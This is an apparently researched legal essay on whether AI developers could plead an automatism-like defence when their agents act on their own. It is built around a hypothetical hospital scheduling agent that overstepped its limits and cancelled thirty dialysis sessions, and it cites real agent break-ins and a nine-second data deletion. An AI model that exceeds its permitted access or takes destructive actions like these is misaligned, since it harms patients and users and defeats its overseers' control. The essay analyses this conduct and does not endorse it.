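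So the prosecution would need to find a person who had committed an offence, perhaps a head of product who approved the release after engineers had warned that the agent ignored written limits. That person would have acted voluntarily, and the company would be guilty too, so an automatism-style plea would not help it. If the prosecution found no such person, section 250 would not apply and the company could deny the offence without needing the plea.

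An organisation can be convicted of corporate manslaughter without proof that any individual committed a crime. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, it is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the victim. A breach is gross if the conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected. Senior management's role must be a substantial element of the breach. The penalty is an unlimited fine.

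This offence concerns how the company ran itself, possibly over years. The agent's conduct is relevant as the means by which bad management killed someone. If the company argued that the agent was out of control, it would come close to making the prosecution's case.

The two statutes may conflict. The 2007 Act abolished the older offence of gross negligence manslaughter for companies, but individuals can still commit it. Read literally, section 250 might bring it back for a company whose senior manager is guilty of it. The courts will have to decide whether Parliament meant that.

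### Making the agent's act the company's act

All these routes avoid the plea by putting a human act on trial. The exception would be a law that treated the agent's acts as the developer's own. The cancellations would then be on trial, and the developer could sensibly say that it had no control over them.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing to take the reports on OpenAI's agents and replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The result, he said, "would read like a criminal indictment" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). But the substitution assumes what a prosecutor would have to establish, that a company is liable for its software's acts as it is for its employees'. American law has made companies criminally liable for their employees' offences for more than a century, under a doctrine called *respondeat superior* ("let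 the master answer"), but no comparable general rule covers their software.

Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, proposed a rule in 2021 for treating an algorithm's acts as a company's. Weigend quotes his claim that "algorithmic action is corporate action" and sets out his test, under which a company should answer for an algorithm if it controls the algorithm and benefits from what the algorithm does. Control means the power to design or modify the algorithm, override its decisions or switch it off. Diamantis added the benefit requirement because control alone would catch too many companies. He wanted such a rule partly because companies might otherwise replace employees with machines to escape liability.

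The hospital developer would probably meet this test, since it designed the agent, was paid for it, and could modify it or switch it off. The hospital would probably meet the test too, since it could also have stopped the agent and wanted a shorter waiting list. Weigend saw this problem with automated cars, where the designer, manufacturer, programmer, seller and corporate owner could all be held responsible, and concluded that legislation would have to settle which of them should be.

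He accepts much of the proposal but would not punish a company every time its machine did harm. He thinks strict criminal liability would discourage useful technology and be hard to reconcile with European ideas of criminal justice. He would require proof that the company was at least negligent in programming, testing or supervising the machine, and that it could have avoided the harm with proper diligence.

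The plea would be of little use to the developer under either version. Diamantis defines control as a set of powers, and a company keeps those powers while its agent is misbehaving. A developer that could have shut the agent down on Friday evening still controlled it on his definition, even if nobody was at work to do so. A developer with none of the powers would fall outside the rule and would not need an excuse. Weigend's version makes the company's own carelessness an issue again, as it was in the other charges. The plea would be useful only under a law that attributed the agent's acts to the developer regardless of control or fault.

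Weigend describes a 2016 Michigan provision that treats an automated driving system as the driver when deciding whether a car has obeyed traffic law. One commentator has argued that manufacturers should therefore be liable for offences that their hardware or software causes. But treating the system as the driver does not by itself make the manufacturer the driver, which would require a separate rule.

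### Who has been prosecuted

Prosecutors have so far found it easier to charge the person in the car than the developer. In March 2018 a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving technology killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was allegedly streaming television on a phone. Bo recounts that prosecutors dropped their investigation of Uber in March 2019, eight months before federal accident investigators found failings by both Vasquez and Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez in 2020 for causing the death by negligence. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Bo considers the case typical of a tendency to focus on the users of autonomous vehicles and overlook their makers.

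The case of Kevin Aziz Riad followed the same pattern. In December 2019 his Tesla, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on, ran a red light near Los Angeles and killed two people in another car. California prosecutors charged Riad with vehicular manslaughter but did not charge Tesla. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 he too received probation. Neither case went to trial, so no court had to decide whether the car's driving was in any sense its maker's act.

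Agents that act without a human directing them have made it harder to avoid asking whose act is on trial. After the summer's break-ins, American lawyers looked first at the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, which requires a defendant to have known the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not look to that statute as it stands. Kiran Raj, another former Justice Department official, told Tucker that even if an agent had intent, it would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer in private practice, disagrees. He told Johnson that only the company involved in the first such incident could say it had not known what its agents might do.

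The dispute is about what people at the companies knew, and nobody in it suggests that they acted involuntarily. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, pointed to a simpler target. He told Tucker that the department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". As of 24 September 2026, the FBI had not announced an investigation of the break-ins, and its director had suggested that it would focus on people who build models to commit crimes.

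In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI was responsible for a shooting at Florida State University, because the accused gunman had allegedly asked ChatGPT about weapons, timing and location. *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026) calls this one of the first public attempts by an American state to explore criminal liability for an AI developer over violence of this kind. In his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, Uthmeier said, "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". Because ChatGPT is not a person, the investigators have to find something that OpenAI did. The case also concerns alleged misuse by a customer, which is very different from an agent escaping its developer's control.

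The closest thing to an automatism-style plea comes from a Chinese prosecution of the developers of a chatbot that produced obscene text. ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology publication, reports that a defence lawyer blamed the foreign models underlying the chatbot, which he said were inherently prone to explicit replies. The appeal court postponed its hearing to get expert evidence on what had caused the output and how far the defendants' changes to the chatbot's instructions had influenced it, so the defendants' own acts were still under examination.

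Executives of AI companies face ordinary criminal charges. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes the indictment of the former chief executive and finance chief of iLearningEngines, an AI education company, for allegedly deceiving investors and lenders about its finances. That case concerns what the two executives said, not what an AI system did. As of early December 2026, no British or American prosecutor appears to have charged a developer over something its system did on its own.

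### Possible charges in the hospital case

An English prosecutor looking at the death of the dialysis patient might consider the following charges. The last is hypothetical.

| Possible charge | Act it targets | Does an automatism-style plea answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate manslaughter | How the developer managed the agent's testing, release and supervision | No. The company organised all of that voluntarily |
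| Gross negligence manslaughter by an individual | One person's decision, such as approving the release | No, unless that person was in a state of automatism when making it |
| Health and safety offence | Running the business in a way that exposed patients to risk | No. The duty is the company's own |
| Unauthorised access to a computer | Making a computer access data, knowing that the access is unauthorised | The developer does not need it, because nobody there knew |
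| New offence attributing an agent's acts to its developer | The thirty cancellations | Possibly, depending on how Parliament worded the offence |

Corporate manslaughter is the natural charge for a death, but it would be hard to prove. The prosecution would have to show that the developer owed a duty of care to a patient it had never dealt with, that its management fell far below a reasonable standard, and that this caused the death despite everything the hospital did. A health and safety charge would be easier to prove. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires a business to protect people it does not employ from risks that its work creates, so far as is reasonably practicable, and the prosecution would not have to prove that the risk killed anyone. The developer would then have to prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable. Its lawyers would do better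 to gather test results and release records than to argue automatism.

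## Ask whether control was wholly lost

If Parliament did allow the hospital developer to be prosecuted for the agent's cancellations, the developer would have to show a complete loss of control. English courts have refused to find such a loss even in drivers who were far less capable than anyone at the developer was that weekend.

### How little control defeats the plea

In *Watmore v Jenkins* (1962), magistrates acquitted a diabetic motorist of dangerous driving because his blood sugar had dropped too low for his brain to work normally (hypoglycaemia). The prosecution appealed, and five High Court judges held that the evidence did not show a "complete destruction of voluntary control". The Court of Appeal preferred the same phrase in *R v Coley* half a century later, as Kopelman (2022) notes in the article *Automatism*.

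*Broome v Perkins* (1987) shows how impaired a driver can be and still have too much control to succeed with an automatism defence. Tattersall (2013), a retired diabetes specialist, describes the journey in *Tattersall's Tales*. Perkins, who had type 1 diabetes, was driving home from work on a familiar route. Over about five miles he swerved many times, strayed onto the wrong side of the road, veered away from a coach and missed a builder's van by inches. He hit a car, got out but could not speak coherently to the people there, then drove home. He remembered none of this, and learned of the accident only because his wife saw the damage and insisted on driving back along the route.

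The magistrates acquitted Perkins, and the prosecution appealed. According to LawTeacher's student summary, *Broome v Perkins* (2018), the High Court did not accept that anyone could drive for several miles without some control. It concluded that his mind must have been controlling his limbs for parts of the journey, and told the magistrates to convict.

The leading case is *Attorney-General's Reference (No 2 of 1992)*, the source of Lord Taylor's remark that partial control is not enough. A lorry driver left the carriageway of a motorway and hit a van that had stopped on the hard shoulder, killing two people. He had spent six of the previous twelve hours at the wheel and had travelled 343 miles. Digestible Notes' *Automatism cases*, another student guide, adds that the tyre marks showed he had braked only at the last moment. His defence was "driving without awareness", a trance-like state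 that long, straight, flat roads can bring on. The jury acquitted him, and the Attorney General asked the Court of Appeal to rule on the point of law, a procedure that leaves the acquittal in place.

The court held in May 1993 that the trial judge should not have let the jury consider automatism. The evidence of the defence's own expert, Professor Brown, was enough to defeat the plea, because he had accepted that a driver in this state can still steer and will usually return to full awareness when something significant appears ahead.

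These rulings follow from the idea that an automaton is not driving at all. *Reforming automatism and insanity* (Claydon, 2015) explains that a driver with even limited control over the vehicle is still driving it. Public safety probably matters too. *Selected road traffic offences* (Ormerod and Laird, 2021) suggests that the danger to other road users may explain why some courts have shown "a marked lack of sympathy" to drivers who plead automatism.

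### Whether the rule is too strict

Tattersall calls the decision in *Broome v Perkins* "very harsh", because hypoglycaemia is a matter of degree. He cites driving-simulator experiments in which people with fairly mild hypoglycaemia drove poorly, did not notice, and could not remember it afterwards. These people fit neither category if the law distinguishes only between full control and no control.

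The court's logic also has a gap. Evidence that Perkins's mind controlled his limbs for parts of a five-mile journey does not establish that it did so when he hit the car. This may not matter when the charge covers the whole course of driving, but it would matter a great deal if the charge concerned only the collision.

Claydon worries more generally that a defendant will struggle to tell an involuntary act from a semi-automatic one, because people are not aware of how they make each of their movements, even when they are well. The rule also produces an odd contrast with insanity, which asks whether the defendant knew what he was doing or knew that it was wrong. A diabetic who has missed his insulin can therefore plead insanity while keeping some control of his movements, but one who has taken it has no defence of automatism unless he has lost control completely.

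The Law Commission's proposed reforms would not help because, as Claydon notes, they would still require a total loss of control. The plea can succeed under that standard. Ingram's *The Defence of Automatism* (2026) describes a recent Crown Court trial in which a jury acquitted a driver who had a medical episode before a fatal collision. The evidence showed that the driver did nothing for a significant period, in which a conscious driver would probably have had time to react. Ingram, whose firm defended the case, warns that brake lights or steering just before an impact are likely to undermine the plea.

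The criticisms are persuasive when the defendant is ill, because it seems unfair to convict someone who could not have done better. They are much less persuasive for a company whose staff were healthy and had working computers.

The ruling in *McGhee* may also count against the hospital developer. A man had taken alcohol with temazepam, a sedative that can loosen inhibitions, and Lord Justice Hughes said that "disinhibition is exactly not automatism". If the hospital agent's conduct resembles any human condition, it is probably disinhibition.

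### The developer's best precedent

*R v Spurge* (1961) gives the developer an excuse based on the failure of a machine, which the automatism cases do not. The Court of Criminal Appeal could see no "real distinction" between a driver who suddenly loses all control of a car because of something that happens to his body and one who loses it because of a sudden defect in the car. In the mechanical-defect defence, a driver pleads that a sudden fault in the vehicle, for which he was not to blame, took away all control.

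A driver can rely on it only under these conditions:

- The defect caused a sudden and total loss of control.
- The driver was in no way at fault for that loss.
- The driver did not know of the defect, and would not have discovered it by taking reasonable care.

The burden of proof works as it does for automatism: once the driver raises a defect, the prosecution must disprove it.

Spurge himself lost. The prosecution said he had taken a dangerous bend too fast, and he replied that braking had pulled his car across the road. But he had known for some time that the brakes did this, according to Commercial Motor's *Reckless, dangerous and careless driving* (1968), a guide for lorry drivers and fleet owners. The court said cases in which the defence could succeed were "rare indeed".

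One of those rare cases is the Supreme Court of Fiji's *Parhar v Reginam* (1963), which followed *Spurge*. Gurdial Singh Parhar, accused by the police of careless driving, said at the earliest opportunity that his brakes had suddenly failed and that he was not to blame. The police never examined the brakes, and the prosecution offered nothing else to contradict him. The Crown did not defend the conviction on appeal, and the court quashed it. Parhar won even though nobody had proved that the brakes failed, because the prosecution had to disprove the failure and had not tried to.

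In England, the Crown Prosecution Service's *Road Traffic* guidance advises the police to consider keeping a vehicle in its post-collision condition after a fatal or serious collision, until the case and any appeal are over. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to preserve its records before the developer updates it.

A defendant who can only suggest an unspecified defect will do worse than Parhar. In *Hougham v Martin* (1964), a car drifted gradually across the road and hit another vehicle. The defence suggested that the car might have had some fault of the kind that affects mass-produced cars. The court called this "merely fanciful", and thought the steering was unlikely to have failed because the car had moved across the road so slowly. An AI developer who argued only that complex AI systems sometimes do strange things would be making the same argument.

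Even a specific defect is not enough if the driver was still making decisions. In *Ali v Reginam* (Supreme Court of Fiji, 1984), a driver testified that a puncture had dragged his car to one side, but he had told the police that he swerved into the oncoming lane on purpose to avoid the vehicle in front. The judge criticised the magistrate's reasoning about the tyre but upheld the conviction, partly because the statement to the police, if true, meant that Ali had still been steering.

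### Why the defence protects users better than makers

*Spurge* excuses a person who is using a machine when it unexpectedly fails, but the AI developer made the machine. When a car's brakes fail without warning, the driver's surprise is a reason to stop blaming the driver and ask whether the manufacturer was at fault.

An American case illustrates both points. On 10 June 2006 Koua Fong Lee was driving his family through St Paul, Minnesota, in a 1996 Toyota Camry. He left the motorway and, by his account, pressed the brakes to no effect. The Camry was going about 75 miles an hour when it hit a car waiting at a red light. Three people in that car died. A jury did not believe Lee about the brakes and convicted him of vehicular homicide, and the judge sentenced him to eight years in prison.

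In 2010 Toyota recalled millions of vehicles over unintended acceleration. The recall did not cover Lee's model, but it prompted his new lawyers to look for similar cases. ABA Journal's *Driver in Fatal Toyota Crash Freed* reports that eleven owners of cars like his testified about unintended acceleration. Prosecution experts had found nothing wrong with his own car, according to CBS News. Prosecutors offered to release him at once if he accepted the conviction and a ten-year driving ban. According to MPR News' *Koua Fong Lee, convicted in Toyota crash, free* (2010), he refused, telling the court, "I did not lie about that". The judge ordered a new trial the same day, citing the new evidence and mistakes by Lee's first lawyer, and the prosecutors dropped the case.

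The same evidence then counted against Toyota. Relatives of the dead sued the company, and Lee joined them. Their engineer told the jury that heat trapped under a plastic cover could make two pulleys in the throttle stick together, according to the Eighth Circuit's judgment on Toyota's appeal, *Adams v. Toyota Motor Corporation*. The jury put 60 percent of the fault on Toyota and 40 percent on Lee. The award came to about $14 million, and Toyota had separately paid a $1.2 billion fine for hiding acceleration problems from regulators, according to Courthouse News. That concealment was Toyota's own conduct and plainly voluntary.

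Lee's case does not bind an English court, and he won a new trial rather than an acquittal under a rule like the one in *Spurge*. But it shows that proof of a hidden defect helps the driver rather than the manufacturer. In the hospital case, the hospital is in Lee's position and the developer is in Toyota's. The hospital could argue that it bought a scheduling agent and got one that exceeded its limits, although it would have to explain why it had given the agent's account access to every booking.

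The developer can answer that it did more than make the agent. If the agent runs on the developer's own computers, the developer is operating it all weekend, which makes the company more like a driver than Toyota was. But to use *Spurge* the developer must show that it was in the position of a driver, and its evidence for that is largely the controls it still had. That evidence weakens its claim that control was wholly lost.

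### When somebody else controls the machine

Aaron Caffrey, a 19-year-old from Dorset, blamed a Trojan for a denial-of-service attack. In September 2001, a flood of traffic from his home computer severely slowed the web systems of the Port of Houston in Texas. The prosecution argued that he had been aiming at another chat room user and hit the port by mistake. According to *Teenage hacker cleared of crashing Houston's computer system* (Arthur, 2003), his alleged motive was revenge on a woman who had been rude about his American girlfriend.

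Caffrey agreed that the attack had come from his computer but argued that other hackers had taken control of it, launched the attack and planted the evidence against him. The Register (2003) reports that investigators found attack tools on the machine but no trace of a Trojan. The prosecution argued that the technology for a self-deleting Trojan did not exist, according to SCL's *Driving a Trojan Horse and Cart through the Computer Misuse Act* (2004). The jury acquitted him after three hours.

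Caffrey's acquittal might encourage a developer, since there was no more evidence of his Trojan than of the imaginary fault in *Hougham v Martin*. But juries give no reasons, and a jury's verdict sets no precedent. Caffrey also blamed other people, whereas the hospital's records rule out an outsider.

### What a developer still controls after release

A car leaves its maker's hands when somebody buys it. An AI system may or may not, depending on how the developer supplies it.

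A developer has very different powers over a model depending on whether it hosts the model or releases its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, and customers use it over the internet. If the developer releases the weights, other people can download a copy and run it on their own machines.

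| Kind of control | Hosted model | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | The developer can stop one agent, one customer's account or the whole service | Only the person running the copy can stop it |
| Access limits | The developer can block particular actions or customers | The developer can set licence terms, which users can ignore |
| Monitoring | The developer can check activity as it happens, within its privacy promises | The developer sees nothing unless users report it |
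| Updates | The developer can change the model or its instructions for everyone | The developer can publish a new version, but users can keep the old one |
| Recall | The developer can withdraw the model from all customers at once | The developer can take down its own download page, but existing copies remain |

A developer that hosts its model has more control over it than a carmaker has over the cars it has sold. Toyota had to ask owners to bring their cars in, whereas the developer can withdraw a faulty model from every customer in one step. That makes a complete loss of control very hard to prove.

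But not every power in the table amounts to control in practice. An off switch is useful only if somebody can reach it in time, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which is too fast for anyone to read an alert and act on it. Only an automatic safeguard, such as Railway's delay on deletions, would have worked. A court that counted the off switch as control over those nine seconds would apply the total-loss rule more harshly than the driving cases do, because Professor Brown's lorry driver could at least have responded to what was in front of him.

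The defence looks stronger when the developer has released downloadable weights. If a stranger runs a copy on a private machine and the agent does harm, the developer cannot stop it, and has lost control as completely as any court could require. But the developer gave up that control when it published the weights, so the loss was not sudden and no defect caused it. A driver who climbs out of a moving car has no control over it when it hits someone, but no court would acquit him for that reason. The prosecution would focus on whether the decision to publish was blameworthy, which is a separate issue from whether control was lost.

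Some products belong partly in each column. A developer might let a hospital run the model on its own computers but keep a remote connection for updates, or host the model while the customer runs the software that carries out its instructions. The court would then have to find out which parts of the system each company could shut off.

### The hospital weekend, minute by minute

The hospital developer hosts its agent, which is why its staff could have stopped it within seconds. Suppose the log gives the following times.

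| Time | What the agent did | What the developer could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 18:30 | Received the manager's request | Anything in the hosted column, though nothing was wrong |
| Friday 18:31 to 21:12 | Filled gaps in the outpatient clinics, as permitted | The same |
| Friday 21:13:05 | Opened the dialysis unit's list | Stopped it with an automatic block, but not by hand |
| Friday 21:13:09 | Cancelled the first dialysis session | The same |
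| Friday 21:24 | Cancelled the second | Stopped the agent by hand, and warned the hospital about the first |
| Saturday 02:10 | Cancelled the Monday session of the woman who later died | Stopped the agent at any time in the previous five hours |
| Sunday 16:40 | Cancelled the thirtieth | Stopped it at any time since Friday night |
| Monday 08:00 | Nothing, but her session should have begun | Warned the hospital before this point, so that it could restore the booking |

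The developer's defence is strongest for the four seconds between 21:13:05 and 21:13:09 on Friday. Nobody could have intervened by hand in that time, so if the charge concerned only the first cancellation, the developer could plausibly say that it had no control over that action at the time. The prosecution would reply that the developer could have installed an automatic block but had relied on a written instruction instead. That criticism is fair, but it concerns what the developer did before Friday.

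The developer never lost control over the service, however. It could have switched the agent off at any moment of the weekend. The agent reached the booking that mattered almost five hours after it first broke its limits and almost 54 hours before the session was due.

The developer's lawyers would say that it is unfair to treat the weekend as a whole and that the court should judge each cancellation separately. A driver whose arm jerks in a spasm does not lose the defence just because he had control of the car a minute earlier. They would have a point, which also makes *Broome v Perkins* unsatisfying. But a driver who recovers control has to use it properly. Ormerod and Laird mention a case in which magistrates were entitled to convict a motorist for braking too heavily after an unexplained initial loss of control. Excusing the first cancellation would not excuse the developer for letting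 the agent make twenty-nine more.

The developer could also argue that it had no control because it did not know it needed to use the switch, just as an unconscious driver does not control a car even with the brake pedal under his foot. But the unconscious driver cannot press the pedal, while the developer's staff could have pressed the switch if they had looked at a screen or if the company had set up an alert to wake them. In this respect the company resembles the lorry driver on the motorway, who was not paying attention but could have come round when something important appeared. The Court of Appeal held that such a driver had kept too much control for automatism.

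The result might change if the off switch failed. Suppose an alert did wake an engineer at 21:20 on Friday and she ordered the agent to stop, but a hidden fault in the developer's own systems kept the agent running and locked her out until Monday. This would be something like Parhar's brake failure, and the developer could say that from 21:20 it had lost control of the agent as well as of what the agent was doing. But it could still have telephoned the hospital, which could have disabled the agent's account in seconds.

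## Test the comparison with a human body

Suppose the hospital developer did lose all control of its agent, because the off switch failed and nobody at the hospital answered the telephone. For an automatism-style plea to succeed, the developer would still have to persuade a court that a company losing control of its software is like a person losing control of an arm, a comparison that is stronger than it first appears.

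### The case for the comparison

Arms and agents both normally do what someone wants. A driver's hands turn the wheel when he decides to turn left, and an agent fills gaps in outpatient clinics when its developer configures it to. But when bees attack the driver, his arms do harm he never decided on, and the agent does harm its developer never decided on when it opens the dialysis unit's list.

The human body and AI systems also work in similar ways, up to a point. Melissaris (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, criminal acts, criminal responsibility*, describes how nerve cells receive signals from the senses, pass them to one another and send commands to the muscles. He says the artificial neural networks behind modern AI work in much the same way, except that their neurons are mathematical functions and their signals are computer code. He accepts that someone could plausibly argue that,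 at that level, people and machines do the same thing.

Neither the driver nor the developer knows exactly how the movement comes about. Claydon pointed out that people are unaware of how they make each of their movements. Programmers used to write the rules that an AI system followed, but with neural networks they supply the data and the system works out what to do with it. Melissaris calls the result opaque and unpredictable even to its programmers.

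The developer can also appeal to fairness. Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, credit Andreas Matthias with coining the term "responsibility gap" to describe harm that nobody seems responsible for. Matthias thought the gap arose because people could neither predict nor control what a learning machine would do. Giannini and Kwik worry that, without more refined rules, the law will make scapegoats of people. Courts acquit unconscious drivers out of much the same concern.

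These similarities help the developer only if they are the reason courts excuse people who act as automatons. Courts excuse such people because their minds did not control what happened and, unless they were at fault beforehand, they could have done nothing about it. So a difference between an arm and an AI agent matters if it means the developer could have done something.

### The choice to build the agent

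Nobody chooses to have a body, but the developer chose to build the agent and sell it to hospitals. The developer could reply that the driver knocked out by the flying stone also chose to drive on a public road, and he still has his defence.

But the driver pleads a weakness that his decision to drive did not create, since any human being can lose consciousness. The agent's tendency to exceed its limits, by contrast, did not exist until the developer trained it.

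In *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016) reject the idea that the people behind a robot should escape liability because it acted on its own. They argue that a robot's unpredictability is itself the reason those people have a duty to take care, just as a tiger's unpredictability is for a zoo manager.

They would limit criminal liability to people who neglect reasonable measures to control the risks, because many robots are useful. That seems right, and it means that a developer's choice to build an agent is not in itself a reason to convict. But a developer has always made a decision that the court can examine, whereas a man who has his first seizure at the wheel may never have made a relevant one.

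### A mind that was working

None of the developer's staff were unconscious, so the developer has to compare itself to the driver attacked by bees. But the bees took control away from that driver, whereas a developer hands it over. Melissaris writes that programmers have "relinquished" control over machines that run on neural networks. He suggests that the machine's own processing contributes so much to the outcome that blaming the programmer appears impermissible. But people relinquish control on purpose. When a company decides to let an agent rearrange hospital bookings without asking anyone, the staff who make that decision are conscious and thinking normally.

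Melissaris's account of a criminal act does not help the developer either. He argues that a criminal act requires conscious control over one's movements and what he calls imagination, the ability to picture what one is doing in its wider setting. He uses this to deny that machines can commit criminal acts, but the people who approved the release of the hospital agent had both conscious control and imagination.

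### An agent has an aim

A reflex, such as the kick when a doctor taps a patient's knee, has no aim. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) draws on experiments in which autonomous AI agents persisted with goals and developed strategies as they worked. The hospital agent's thirty cancellations, each followed by a new outpatient appointment, look much more like that behaviour than like a reflex.

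The developer can reasonably reply that a person in a state of automatism can do complicated things that seem to have a purpose. In *R v Parks* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal of a man who had driven to his parents-in-law's house and stabbed his mother-in-law to death, apparently while asleep. English courts would probably treat him as insane, since they regard sleepwalking as a disease of the mind, but they would not take the length of his drive as proof that he was awake.

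The problem with this reply is that people gave the agent its aim. Nobody had asked Parks to go to the house, but the hospital agent was trying to clear a backlog, which was the job the developer had built it for and the manager had given it. Gless and her co-authors discuss an accident in South Korea in which a robot vacuum cleaner sucked up the hair of a woman napping on the floor. It seems to have mistaken her hair for dust, but it was cleaning the floor, as its makers had designed it to do.

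German criminal lawyers have argued for decades about whether an act needs an aim. Some count any movement as an act if nobody else controls it, while others require that a person willed it to achieve a purpose. Gless and colleagues note that an AI system can work out the steps towards a goal but, at least when they wrote, could not set goals for itself. Whether it can "act" depends on which definition is used.

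Neither definition of an act helps the developer. If self-directed movement is enough, the agent acts for itself and is not the developer's limb. If an act requires a purpose of one's own, the agent does not act, and the purpose behind the cancellations belongs to the people who set the goal. The developer would have a better case if its agent had abandoned the clinics and spent the weekend on something nobody had given it a reason to do.

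### Many copies, and the power to change them

A person has one body, but a developer can run thousands of copies of the same model. Suppose forty hospitals each ask the scheduling agent to clear a backlog once a week, and it breaks its limits in one of every thousand such requests. Any one hospital has about a 5 percent chance of seeing this in a year. The developer has about an 88 percent chance of seeing it at one or more hospitals, and should expect roughly two cases a year.

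The developer might reply that some driver somewhere will also have a stroke at the wheel this month, and nobody thinks that makes driving a crime. But no single person puts all those drivers on the road, and one driver's stroke is no sign that the others will have one. The forty agents share a model, so they probably share the flaw, and the developer could protect every hospital at once with one correction.

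People have much less power over their own bodies than a developer has over its system. Someone with epilepsy can take medication and give up driving, but cannot redesign the brain that causes the seizures. The developer may not know how to train the tendency out of its model either, but it does not need to, because it can stop the agent from editing any booking outside the clinics a hospital has assigned to it.

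The developer also makes money from the agent. Gless and her co-authors explain that German law imposes criminal product liability because a producer lawfully creates a risk for everybody else in pursuit of its own economic interests. In return, the producer must keep watching the product after selling it, and must warn customers, recall it or stop selling it when necessary. Profit matters less than the other differences, since a lorry driver earns a living from driving and can still plead automatism, but it explains why a court would expect the developer to spend money on preventing the risk.

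### Internal and external causes

If a court accepted the comparison with a body despite all this, it would have to apply the rest of the law of automatism, including the distinction between external causes, which lead to an acquittal, and internal ones, which can lead to an insanity verdict. Either kind of cause might have sent the agent to the dialysis list.

| Cause | Nearest human case | Probable classification |
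|---|---|---|
| A tendency the model acquired in training | An epileptic seizure | Internal |
| The manager's request to clear a backlog | The rejection in *Rabey* | Internal, because the trigger was an ordinary event |
| A line that a stranger planted in a referral letter | A blow to the head | External |
| A faulty update from the developer | Insulin taken as prescribed in *Quick* | External, although the developer made the drug as well as taking it |

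The hospital's records rule out a planted instruction, so the cause must be either the agent's training or the manager's request. The developer would argue that the request was the cause, since an AI agent never acts without some input. But *Rabey* held that the ordinary disappointments of life are not an external cause, and clearing backlogs is an ordinary part of this agent's work. A court that followed *Rabey* would therefore look for the cause in the agent rather than in the request.

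Mr Justice Devlin's reason for the distinction, that a disease may strike again, supports the same conclusion. An agent that crosses its limits because of its training will have the same training when it is next used, which makes it what the cases call a continuing danger.

The insanity defence would make no sense for the developer, however. The *M'Naghten* test concerns the defendant's own understanding, and no one at the company had impaired understanding. Nor could a court order hospital treatment for a company. Its lawyers might therefore compare a flaw in training to a cramp, an internal cause that should logically lead to an acquittal but falls in a gap in the case law.

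The argument is ingenious, and objections based on intuition alone would not defeat it. The better objection is that the gap in the law exists because hardly any defendant has ever pleaded cramp. A judge who filled it in the defendant's favour here would be acquitting outright a company whose product might do the same thing in thirty-nine other hospitals.

Tampering gives a developer a more promising argument, because an outsider's interference resembles a blow to the head, which the law treats as an external cause. But an attacker who hid one instruction in a letter the agent read can hide another, and the weakness that let the agent obey it may remain. The distinction between external and internal causes therefore predicts danger no better for agents than for diabetics.

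In English civil law, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel, has drawn a similar distinction between external and internal causes, though it was considering causation rather than automatism. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce's July 2026 statement compares a developer whose system a criminal misuses to a knife manufacturer, who is not generally liable for stabbings. It takes a stricter view of what a system does autonomously, partly because there may be nobody else to hold responsible.

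It is also unclear what the cause is supposed to be internal to. If the agent is the developer's limb, its training is internal to the developer. A developer that insists the fault came from outside is treating the agent as a separate machine that failed. That is the argument from *Spurge*, and it doesn't need the comparison with an arm.

### Artificial limbs that use AI

AI forms part of a person's bodily movement in some artificial limbs. Weinberger and Greenbaum, in *Are BMI Prosthetics Uncontrollable Frankensteinian Monsters?*, discuss limbs that work through a brain-machine interface, which reads signals from the user's brain or nerves and turns them into movement. The signals are noisy, so the software has to estimate which movement the user wants and filter out signals it classifies as mistakes. Users find the concentration needed to control the limb exhausting, which gives designers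 a reason to let the software predict the next movement.

Suppose a user nearly always makes movement A, then B, then C, and the software learns the pattern. One day the user makes A and B but intends to do D next. The software either filters out the signal for D as noise or starts C before the signal arrives, and the arm hits a bystander.

The user has a strong case for automatism, because the arm is in practice part of the user's body and it moved without the user's mind directing it. But a court would struggle to classify the cause. The software came from a manufacturer, which suggests an external cause, as with injected insulin. Other facts suggest an internal cause: the software is a lasting part of how the user moves, it has learned from the user's habits, and it may well do the same thing again. Weinberger and Greenbaum describe sane automatism as needing an external factor that nobody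 could predict, but English courts ask separately whether the cause was external and whether it was predictable.

They also describe implants in the posterior parietal cortex, a part of the brain involved in planning movements. These can make an artificial arm move more smoothly, but the arm may start moving before the user is aware of deciding to move it. Some experiments suggest that people can cancel a movement their brain has begun unconsciously, until about a fifth of a second before it happens. An implant that reads the plan too early might take away that chance. They acknowledge that other researchers dispute the findings of those experiments.

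Nobody had a chance to stop the hospital agent either, because it cancelled its first dialysis session four seconds after opening the list. But someone who has lost the use of an arm accepts a replacement that acts too hastily because the alternative may be one that is tiring to use, or no replacement at all. The developer could simply have made the agent ask permission before cancelling a session.

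Weinberger and Greenbaum suggest that the engineers who wrote the software might not be criminally liable either. They compare the arm's blow with "Move 37", a move that Google's AlphaGo program made against one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Experts first took the move for a blunder, but it arguably won the game. They argue that since AlphaGo's programmers could not take credit for thinking of the move, an engineer should not be blamed for a blow that nobody programmed.

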